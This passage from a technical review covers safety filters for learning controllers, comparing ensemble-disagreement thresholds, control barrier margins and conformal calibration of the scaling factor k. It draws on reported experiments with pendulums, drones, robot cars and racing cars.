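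Each network's tube is narrow because the published formula allows for only one standard deviation of predicted noise per step. A normally distributed disturbance exceeds that in the harmful direction 16% of the time. The safety argument assumes that the true state always lies inside one of the tubes or between them. Gronauer and colleagues call this assumption very strong, because the model is accurate only where there are data.

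X-MPSC has no explicit rule against entering regions without data, but its plans must end in a terminal set. The algorithm estimates this set as the convex hull of earlier states from which the filter found a plan. This keeps the agent near its data, although the hull also includes any gaps between groups of visited states.

X-MPSC was tested on a pendulum, a cart-pole, a two-jointed arm and a drone, starting from 8,000 recorded steps of a safe controller. It had far fewer violations than most of the five safe-learning methods it was compared with, though one did about as well on the drone. Adding a physical model with parameters 20% off cut violations by roughly another factor of ten. On the pendulum, larger ensembles had fewer violations on average across 54 configurations with one, three or five networks. The solver usually failed to find a plan in at most 2% of steps, but in the worst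 case on the arm it failed in about 39%. When it fails, the machine follows the rest of the last successful plan.

### UPSi against X-MPSC

Frauenknecht and colleagues compared the two filters on three simulated tasks, with eight random seeds each. A pendulum had to swing up without entering a forbidden range of angles, a cart had to move one metre while its pole stayed within 24 degrees of vertical, and a drone had to climb half a metre without tilting more than 10 degrees. They applied both filters to the same learning algorithm, MBPO, which trains its policy on short simulated runs of the ensemble. The other baselines were MBPO and SAC without a filter.

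UPSi had fewer violations than X-MPSC on all three tasks, with larger reductions on the cart-pole and the drone, and its rewards matched those of the other methods. The paper plots the violations as curves without giving totals, but it reports the number of steps at which a filter found no plan.

| Task | Steps without a plan, UPSi | Steps without a plan, X-MPSC | Actions changed after training, UPSi | Actions changed after training, X-MPSC |
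|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.04% | 0.56% | 11–52% | 0–50% |
| Cart-pole | 0.75% | 7.15% | 46–96% | 0–80% |
| Drone | 0.42% | 0.65% | 81–100% | 0–39% |

The ranges show the lowest and highest values across the seeds. On the cart-pole, X-MPSC had no plan for 3,660 of about 51,000 training steps, compared with 382 for UPSi. UPSi also intervened much more. On the drone, it changed at least four of every five actions, though some of the changes may have been tiny.

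This is the closest published work comes to testing a threshold against a margin, but it does not isolate the effect of the threshold, because the two filters also differ in their tubes, solvers and tuning. Frauenknecht and colleagues chose UPSi's settings by a grid search on these tasks, and gave X-MPSC the settings that its own paper reported as best. They attribute the gain to the threshold, which stops a plan from exploiting errors in the model, but they report no run of UPSi without it.

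The tested version also lacks the guarantee. It keeps only the planned path in the certain set, not the whole tube, and it uses no feedback controller. It widens the tube by adding variances at each step instead of half-widths, which is right for independent random shocks but not for errors that persist. In the gusty example, adding variances gives a half-width of 0.033 after ten steps, while adding half-widths gives 0.103. The noise limit covers 95% of the predicted distribution for the cart-pole, 70% for the pendulum and only 40% for the drone, although the paper suggests 99%. If the search keeps failing until the last plan runs out, the agent's own action goes to the machine unchecked.

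Slow computation is another obstacle. Each decision for the drone took 10 to 26 seconds, but the drone in Gronauer and colleagues' version of the task receives 50 measurements a second. Frauenknecht and colleagues name the slow solver and the simplifications as the main limitations.

### Letting the certain set grow

An agent that must stay where the networks agree can still learn about new places because a ξ below 1 admits a fringe where the networks disagree a little. Data from the fringe reduce the disagreement there and just beyond it, so the allowed set expands. A ξ closer to 1 makes the fringe thinner and exploration slower.

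UPSi's theory assumes that the set never shrinks. Retraining can break this assumption, because networks that agreed about a state after one round may disagree about it after the next. A plan that was valid before retraining may then cross an excluded region.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of certain set to train a safety filter. It counts leaving the set as a failure, so the filter learns to stay inside. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) starts from a related problem. Safety filters for robots that work from camera images can confidently classify risky situations as safe when those situations are unlike the training data.

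### Screening barrier parameters

A threshold on disagreement can also apply to predictions about the filter itself. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Kim, Kee and Panagou, 2026) uses an ensemble to choose α while the robot moves. The equations of motion are known, so the networks do not predict the next state. A small α makes the robot slow, while a large α lets it approach an obstacle so fast that its motors can no longer satisfy the barrier condition.

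The induction proof still holds if α changes from step to step, since (1 − α)h(x) is nonnegative for any α between 0 and 1. However, changing α can leave a later step with no admissible action. For most of the robots Kim and colleagues study, the condition has two such parameters, because the motors affect position only through speed.

The training data came from many simulated runs with random starting states, obstacles and parameters. Each run received two scores. The first is a risk score based on the barrier constraint along the run. If it is below a known limit, the constraint held throughout. The second measures how long the robot made slow progress towards its goal. Three networks learned to predict both scores, each with its own predicted noise.

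While the robot drives, the controller samples candidate parameters near the current ones and applies two tests. The first rejects a candidate if the networks' disagreement exceeds a threshold. It measures disagreement with the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which, like UPSi's ratio, weighs the gaps between the means against the predicted noise. The second test averages the worst 5% of each network's predicted risk scores, which for a normal distribution gives the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations. This average must be below the limit for all three networks. The controller then picks the passing candidate with the best predicted progress. The published algorithm has no step for when every candidate fails.

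The first threshold comes from conformal prediction. Kim and colleagues recorded the largest disagreement along each of 200,000 simulated runs and set the threshold at the 95th percentile. A new run from the same distribution then has at least a 95% chance of staying below the threshold throughout. This guarantee limits how often the test rejects familiar situations, but not how often unfamiliar ones pass or how inaccurate the predictions that pass can be.

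Kim and colleagues ran 100 trials per system. In the table, a failure is a collision or a step with no admissible action, and the times are averages over successful trials only.

| System | Fixed small α | Fixed large α | Ensemble, nearest obstacle only | Ensemble, all obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 0%, 31.1 s | 39%, 10.3 s | 11%, 23.9 s | 0%, 10.8 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 1%, 29.2 s | 4%, 11.6 s | 11%, 16.2 s | 0%, 16.8 s |
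| 3D quadrotor | 0%, 24.6 s | 21%, 12.5 s | 2%, 17.0 s | 0%, 15.1 s |
| Car, moving obstacles | 0%, 19.9 s | 84%, 4.2 s | 2%, 8.6 s | 1%, 9.8 s |

With all obstacles as input, the method was almost as safe as the small α, or safer, and 1.6 to 2.9 times as fast. Zero failures in 100 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3% at 95% confidence. Some of the gain may be possible without networks, since a controller that optimised α inside its own planner had no failures on the wheeled robot and the 3D quadrotor, although it took 29 and 23 seconds respectively.

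The version in the fourth column is the most informative about thresholds. It used the same tests on disagreement and risk, but its networks received data only about the nearest obstacle, and it failed in 11% of trials on two of the systems. A second obstacle that none of the networks can detect would not make their predictions differ, so a test on disagreement would miss it. Kim and colleagues did not check whether the networks agreed before each failure, but changing how the networks represent the obstacles removed almost all of the failures.

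### Networks that agree and are wrong

An unrecorded load on the cart is a milder case of the same problem. The five networks agree on a drift of 0.011, while the loaded cart drifts by 0.017. Because they agree, G is close to 1 and the state is in the certain set. But the networks also predict a noise level of 0.006, which adds 0.0155 per step to the half-width of UPSi's full tube. This covers the constant drift error of 0.006 at every step. The simplified tube grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so the loaded cart leaves it at the seventh step. The plans in the experiments were longer, at 9 to 15 steps.

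Neither tube helps when the floor drops away beyond the data. Suppose the networks all extrapolate the old trend at x = 0.9, predicting drifts between 0.0109 and 0.0111 and a noise level of 0.0005. G is 0.98, which passes any threshold that Frauenknecht and colleagues used. If the true drift is 0.030, the error is 0.019, but the tube's half-width after one step is only 0.0013, and a margin of 3σ would be 0.0002. Raising ξ to 0.99 would exclude this state, but also many where the networks are right, because the disagreement could then be at most a tenth of the noise.

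A threshold also fails if disagreement does not increase with error. In Vakalis's learned simulators, the rank correlation between the two was 0.027 under random actions, so a threshold would have rejected good predictions about as often as bad ones. Planning many steps ahead adds another risk. Berger and colleagues found that long predictions in compressed state spaces moved back towards familiar regions while the robot went elsewhere. A filter that checked whether such a prediction stayed in the certain set would pass the later steps, because the networks agree about the predicted states, even though the robot is not in them.

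## Choosing the scaling factor

A margin of kσ requires a value for k but no threshold. If k is too small, the filter allows actions that violate the barrier condition on the true system, and if k is too large, it blocks safe actions. At x = 0.9, the upper limit on the action is 0.090 − 0.0141k, which reaches zero at k = 6.4. At any larger k, a machine that can stop but not reverse has no admissible action there.

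A machine that can reverse faces other limits on k. If the networks disagree about the motor with a standard deviation of σ_b, pushing back stops helping once k exceeds 0.1/σ_b. This limit is 20 for σ_b = 0.005 and 2 for σ_b = 0.05. With a wall on either side, no action meets both barrier conditions if the walls are closer together than 2kσ/α. For σ = 0.0014, α = 0.2 and k = 10, that distance is 0.14. Yet the example in which the floor drops away beyond the data needed a larger k, 13.4.

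### Constants and searches

The simplest choice is a factor of 2 or 3, taken from a table of the normal distribution. Wang and colleagues use 3 but describe it as tunable, since a larger factor shrinks the safe set. A normally distributed error exceeds 3σ in the harmful direction about once in 740 draws, but only if σ is its true standard deviation. An ensemble's spread can differ from that standard deviation, as Singh's measurements on the robot model showed.

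A designer can also try several values in simulation and keep the smallest one that produces no violations. This tests the whole loop, including a policy that exploits the model's errors, but it needs many episodes. A value of k that leads to a violation in 1% of episodes still passes a test of 100 episodes with probability 37%. If the designer tries five such values independently, at least one passes with probability 90%. The designer therefore needs to test the chosen value again on fresh episodes, and at least 299 without a violation are needed to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The result holds only for the simulator, which may not include the wet floor.

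A tuned factor can also compensate for excess caution elsewhere in the filter. This may have happened when Frauenknecht and colleagues' grid search for the drone gave a low noise limit. A tuned factor therefore does not correspond to any particular probability of safety.

### Measuring errors in units of the spread

Instead of assuming how large the errors are relative to σ, the designer can measure it. This takes some recorded transitions that the networks did not train on. For each one, the designer computes a score,

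s = (h(x̂') − h(x')) / σ_h,

where σ_h is the spread in h, such as √(∇hᵀΣ∇h). A positive score means that the model was too optimistic about h. The margin kσ_h covers the transition if s ≤ k, and a miss is a transition that it does not cover. Setting k to the 95th percentile of the scores covers 95% of the held-out transitions. Because the score compares values of h directly, k also absorbs the errors from ignoring curvature or from poorly estimated covariances.

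Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, explain why dividing by σ helps. Without the division, the errors still give valid intervals, but these have the same width everywhere. That uniform width left the conformal baseline on Wang and colleagues' pendulum with an empty safe set.

Recalibration corrects every confidence level at once. The model predicts a distribution for each held-out outcome, and the designer records the percentile of that distribution at which the true outcome fell. The designer then fits an increasing function R that maps each predicted level to the fraction of outcomes that fall below it. If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the predicted 95th percentile, R maps 95% to 80%. To get a real 95% bound, the designer uses the predicted level that R maps to 95%. If the predictions are normal distributions,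 that level corresponds to a number of standard deviations, k, so recalibration gives a value of k for every confidence level.

Kuleshov and colleagues tested this on eight public data sets, measuring calibration error as the sum of squared gaps between stated and observed frequencies. For an approximate Bayesian network, recalibration reduced the error on all eight, from a range of 0.043–0.205 to 0.015–0.065. Ensembles without recalibration had errors of 0.027–0.242. The method is guaranteed to give correct frequencies only in the limit of many independent data points from one distribution. It also gives little information about rare events, because 1,000 held-out points are too few to locate the 99.995th percentile.

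In *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) recalibrate after each round of data collection by splitting the data, retraining the model on one part and refitting R on the other. Applied to Chua and colleagues' ensemble, the algorithm reached near-optimal reward on a simulated running robot with half as many samples as the previous best method. In a supermarket stock-planning task with a dropout network, recalibration cut stockouts from 5.4% to 2.8% of units shipped but raised waste from 1.0% to 2.2%. Malik and colleagues point out that an agent with a miscalibrated interval is more likely to enter a failure state, but ran no experiment on safety.

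### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction uses the percentile of the scores to give a guarantee that holds for any number of data points. Let δ be the accepted probability of a miss.

1. Train the ensemble on part of the data and hold back n transitions.
2. For each of these, compute the score s = (h(x̂') − h(x')) / (σ_h + c), where c is a small positive constant.
3. Sort the scores and set k to the one at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, counting from the smallest.
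4. Use k(σ_h + c) as the margin.

With 99 held-back transitions and δ = 5%, k is the 95th smallest score. The proof needs only exchangeability, the property behind the one-in-six chance for five networks. If the next transition is exchangeable with the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks in the joint ranking. The margin fails only if the score takes one of the top five ranks, which has a probability of 5%. The errors need not be normal, and even a useless σ gives 95% coverage, though with margins that are too wide in some regions and too narrow in others.

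The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, and the designer has only one. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) gives the distribution of the coverage for a fixed set. With n = 99 and δ = 5%, the coverage has a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

The constant c prevents division by zero. *Randomized neural operator for parametric PDEs with fast training* (2026), on networks that solve families of differential equations, sets it to 10⁻⁸, far below the usual spread. The choice matters more for a safety margin. For the cart with the unrecorded load, the spread is near zero but the drift is off by 0.006, so c = 10⁻⁸ gives a score of 600,000. If such transitions make up more than a share δ of the held-back data, k becomes enormous and the margin blocks everything wherever the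 networks disagree at all. If they are rarer, k does not account for them, and the margin for the loaded cart is almost zero. Setting c to about 0.001, the size of an error that matters at the wall, would give a score of 6.

### A budget for a whole run

A controller takes many steps, and a miss can happen at any of them. Suppose the designer accepts a 5% chance of at least one miss during a run of 1,000 steps. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, even if the events depend on each other. Dividing the 5% evenly across the steps therefore allows a miss probability of 0.00005 per step.

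If the errors are normal with a known standard deviation, this requires k = 3.9, and the limit on the action at x = 0.9 falls to 0.035. With only five networks, the Student's t calculation that gave a factor of 3.40 for 95% two-sided coverage now gives about 19. The filter would then make the point back away from 0.9 at a speed of 0.18.

Split conformal prediction needs n + 1 to be at least 1/δ, because otherwise the position in step 3 lies beyond the largest score. For δ = 0.00005, that means at least 19,999 held-back transitions, and with exactly that many, k is the largest score. At 50 steps per second, the 1,000 steps last 20 seconds. Covering one hour with the same budget takes about 3.6 million held-back transitions, or k = 5.0 under the normal assumption.

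The usual response is to calibrate on whole runs, applying the conformal rule to the largest score in each. The resulting margin covers every step of a new run with probability 95%, and calibration needs at least 19 runs instead of 19,999 separate transitions. Only the runs have to be exchangeable, so steps within a run may depend on each other. However, there is a 5% chance of drawing 19 runs for which the true coverage is below 85%. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) applies this method to barrier conditions by building the controller from a conformal quantile of the model's error over a finite horizon.

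Seo and colleagues, whose filter protects robots that work from camera images, set their disagreement threshold using a high quantile of the disagreement in each run instead of the maximum. This guarantees that in most familiar runs, most steps stay below the threshold. A barrier condition needs a stronger guarantee, because the few steps above the threshold could be the ones beside an obstacle.

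The even split is also conservative because it counts every miss as a safety failure, even though an isolated miss far from the boundary is harmless.

### Coverage on average and coverage at the boundary

The conformal guarantee is an average over all the states the system visits. Suppose an agent spends 96% of its steps in open space, where the errors stay below 1σ, and 4% beside the wall, where the error is 13.4σ. The 95th percentile of the scores comes from open space, so k is at most 1. Overall coverage is 96%, above the promised 95%, but coverage beside the wall is zero. In open space, the filter would have permitted the same actions without the margin.

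Dividing by σ helps only to the extent that σ is larger where the errors are larger, and the same is true of recalibration. Malik and colleagues prove that a calibrated model gives the correct average value for a policy, which suits a reward that adds up over many steps. But a barrier condition has to hold at every step, so overestimating the error far from the safety boundary does not make up for underestimating it near the boundary.

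One remedy is to compute a separate k from the transitions near the boundary, such as those with h below 0.1. The proof then holds within that group, and in the example k rises to 13.4. But an agent with a working filter rarely goes there, and the group needs its own 19 transitions for 95% coverage, or 19,999 to meet the budget for a whole run. Narrowing the group to a single state would require an assumption, such as a known Lipschitz constant, because two systems can agree on every recorded transition and still differ at that state.

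### A policy that changes

Exchangeability fails when the agent behaves differently from when it recorded the data. In the example with twenty lanes, calibration on randomly chosen lanes would have shown a miss rate of 2.3% for k = 2, compared with 37% in the lane that the trained policy chose. Changing k also changes the agent's behaviour, because a larger k makes the filter intervene earlier and sends the system to other states.

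Several replies are available, each with a price:

- **Calibrate the final controller.** *Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses calibration runs from a controller that already contains the trained error predictor, and supposes that new runs are exchangeable with these. Any later change to the controller calls for new runs.
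- **Weight the scores.** If the new policy visits an input ten times as often as the old one did, its score counts ten times as much. These ratios are hard to estimate when the inputs have many components, and *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) builds its threshold without estimating them directly. In the lane example, a policy that always takes one lane makes the data from the other nineteen worthless, and 19,999 transitions shrink to about 1,000. States that the old policy never reached have no scores to weight.
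- **Adjust k while the system runs.** This works without exchangeability, but the guarantee is weaker.

### Adjusting the factor from observed errors

A filter learns at every step how wrong its last prediction was. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use this to correct the target. At step t, the margin is the quantile of past scores for a miss rate δₜ, and afterwards

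δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + λ(δ − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ is a learning rate. A miss lowers δₜ and widens the next margin, and a covered step narrows it slightly.

Adding up the updates over T steps shows that the average miss rate equals δ + (δ₁ − δ_{T+1})/(λT). The rate δₜ can never fall below −λ, because the margin is infinite whenever δₜ is negative and no miss can then occur. The average miss rate is therefore at most

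δ + (δ₁ + λ)/(λT),

however the errors arise. With δ = δ₁ = λ = 0.05, there can be at most 52 misses in 1,000 steps.

The difficulty is the order of those misses. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the data stream. If λ is 0.005, a sudden persistent error after 1,000 small ones can cause nine misses in a row before the margin catches up. In the wall example, the point crossed the wall on the fourth step. With λ = 0.05, the margin becomes infinite after two misses, and the filter then needs a fallback because no action passes the test. A very small δ makes the rule unusable, since at δ = 0.00005 one miss leaves the margin infinite for the next 20,000 steps.

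*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to a limit on total cost instead of a barrier. The planner adds κ times an uncertainty u to the predicted cost of each step. After each episode, κ rises in proportion to the amount by which the true cost exceeded the limit C, or falls if the cost was below it. Ma and colleagues prove that, in a system with finitely many states, a suitable penalty makes every policy during training safe with high probability. But that penalty is so conservative that there may be no policy that satisfies the limit, and there is no such proof for the adjustable κ.

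In 100 random grid worlds, the adaptive penalty led to no violations during training, while every fixed κ tested, from 0 to 0.1, led to some. The same value was too low for some worlds and too high for others. On a simulated running robot with a speed limit, the adaptive version violated the limit in an average of 1.7 of 100 training episodes. Fixed values of 0 and 0.1 led to many violations, and a fixed value of 10 kept the agent from learning to run. In an image-based racing task, the cost limit was zero, so κ could rise but never fall, and about 93 of 200 episodes still had violations. For systems with measured states, Ma and colleagues used the largest predicted noise among the networks as u, so their penalty, like CAPSULE's margin, did not measure disagreement.

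### Calibrating learned safety filters

Recent work applies conformal methods to the safety filter instead of the dynamics model. The filter is a learned value function V, which estimates how close the system will come to failure if a learned safe policy takes over. If V is too low after the task policy's next action, the safe policy takes control.

Tabbara and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that had to overtake one vehicle and avoid an oncoming one. They trained five value functions from different starting weights. For calibration, they took one state from each of 10,000 runs, followed the safe policy from there, and measured how much V had overestimated the result. They then lowered V by the 94% quantile of these overestimates before comparing it with zero.

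| Filter | Quantile of the overestimate | Runs with a violation, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Value function 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Value function 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| Value function 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Value function 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Value function 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| Ensemble, choosing a member at every step | – | 4% |
| Ensemble, keeping a member until the danger passes | – | 6% |
| No filter | – | 46% |

Ranking the five value functions by quantile gave the same order as ranking them by violation rate. Calibration therefore identified the bad value function but did not fix it. The largest correction made the safe policy take over early, in states unlike those it had trained on. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge this shift. Violations did not fall steadily as they made the correction stricter, although 50 runs are too few to show small differences.

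The ensemble performed nearly as well as its best member even though it included the bad one. The task policy keeps control if at least one corrected value function rates its action as safe, which is the reverse of the worst-network rule. Each correction may fail with probability 6%, and choosing the most optimistic of five can raise that to as much as 30%, so the guarantee for a single member does not carry over to the ensemble.

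For this reason they add a second stage, which tests the finished controller on fresh runs. With 2 failures in 50 runs, the share of safe runs is at least 88% with 95% confidence. With no failures, 59 runs are enough to show a share of at least 95% at the same confidence. This stage avoids both the horizon problem and the problem of the changed policy, because it counts whole runs of the controller that will drive. The bound applies only to starting states and traffic like those in the test.

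Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the correction while the system runs, using the rule from Gibbs and Candès. They first tested this on a simulated car that used images to steer past two obstacles to a goal, with a target miss rate of 20%, λ = 0.05 and runs of about 600 steps. Under the training conditions, a fixed threshold led to 1.2 unsafe steps per run and the adaptive one to none, and the adaptive filter used the safe policy more than twice as often as the fixed one. When random disturbances changed the steering, the fixed threshold led to 4.8 unsafe steps per run and the adaptive one to 1.7.

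The second test, with a car among fixed and movable obstacles, also varied the target miss rate. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, target 50% | 54.1 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, target 20% | 36.0 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, target 10% | 19.9 | 0.80 |

An unsafe step here is one where the learned V was too low, not a collision. The theorem also limits only how often V at the next step falls below the bound the filter had computed. If V is consistently wrong about an obstacle, its successive values agree and the rule measures no error. Huriot and colleagues assume that errors in V accompany real changes in safety.

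Seo and colleagues' results show how much a calibrated threshold can matter. In a simulated car task, their conformal threshold let the filter recognise 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. With the threshold raised by 0.3, the filter recognised only 43% of unsafe states, and with it lowered by 0.3, it recognised 85% of safe states. When a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, 41% of runs failed without a filter, 30% with a filter that ignored disagreement, and 20% with their filter. Another uncertainty measure, calibrated in the same way, reduced failures to 18%, but left 28% of runs unfinished, compared with 8% for theirs. Seo and colleagues state that the conformal guarantee covers only familiar data. It limits false alarms but does not guarantee how many dangerous states the filter will detect.

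### Varying the barrier condition with confidence

*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) varies α instead of adding a margin. Its filter uses known equations of motion, and the uncertainty concerns the driving policy. A network trained to reproduce the policy's sensor readings performs poorly on unfamiliar ones, and the filter treats poor reproduction as low confidence. The filter sets α between 0.08 at no confidence and 0.55 at full confidence.

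The experiments simulated a small racing car for 60 laps per filter on three tracks with sharper corners than those in training. The filter's equations assumed a friction of 1.05, but the true friction was 0.6 in half of the tests.

| Filter | Crashes, friction 1.05 | Crashes, friction 0.6 | Lap time, 1.05 | Lap time, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 60 | 23.6 s | – |
| α = 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 31.4 s | 31.3 s |
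| α = 0.55 | 0 | 10 | 30.4 s | 31.9 s |
| α set by confidence | 0 | 0 | 30.2 s | 30.8 s |

The speed gain over the cautious filter is 2% to 4%, and no crashes in 60 laps is compatible with a crash rate of up to 5% per lap. The confidence signal cannot detect friction, so a wet patch on a familiar straight would leave α at 0.55. As Borquez and Fisac point out, the signal worked because the corners that looked unfamiliar were also those where low friction mattered.

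Lowering α also tightens the condition less as the system nears the boundary, whereas the margin kσ does not shrink with h. For example, lowering α from 0.55 to 0.08 tightens the condition by 0.47h, which is 0.047 at h = 0.1 but only 0.0047 at h = 0.01.

### What barrier papers report about k

| Work | Factor | Origin of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 2 | Normal distribution, 95% |
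| Dhiman and colleagues | 1.64 for 95%, 2.33 for 99% | Normal distribution, for a chosen probability |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 | Same constant in all experiments |
| Gronauer and colleagues | 1 | Part of the tube formula |
| Kaypak and colleagues | 1, times the Lipschitz constant | Follows from their proof |
| Frauenknecht and colleagues | Covers 40% to 95% of the predicted noise | Grid search on each task |
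| Kushwaha and Biron | No σ; 95th or 99th percentile of the error | Held-out data |
| Luo and Ma | None | Every network must pass |

The factors in the first five rows do not depend on how large the model's errors turned out to be. Wang and colleagues varied the number of training samples but not the factor, and Narava and colleagues report no run of CAPSULE without its margin. The clearest tests of several settings are Ma and colleagues' comparison of fixed values of κ and Huriot and colleagues' comparison of target miss rates, neither of which involves barrier conditions. An equivalent test for a barrier filter would train the same agent at k = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 and report, for each, the violations, the reward and the share of steps near the boundary on which the error exceeded the margin. The run at k = 0 matters most because it would show how much of the safety comes from the filter without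 any margin.
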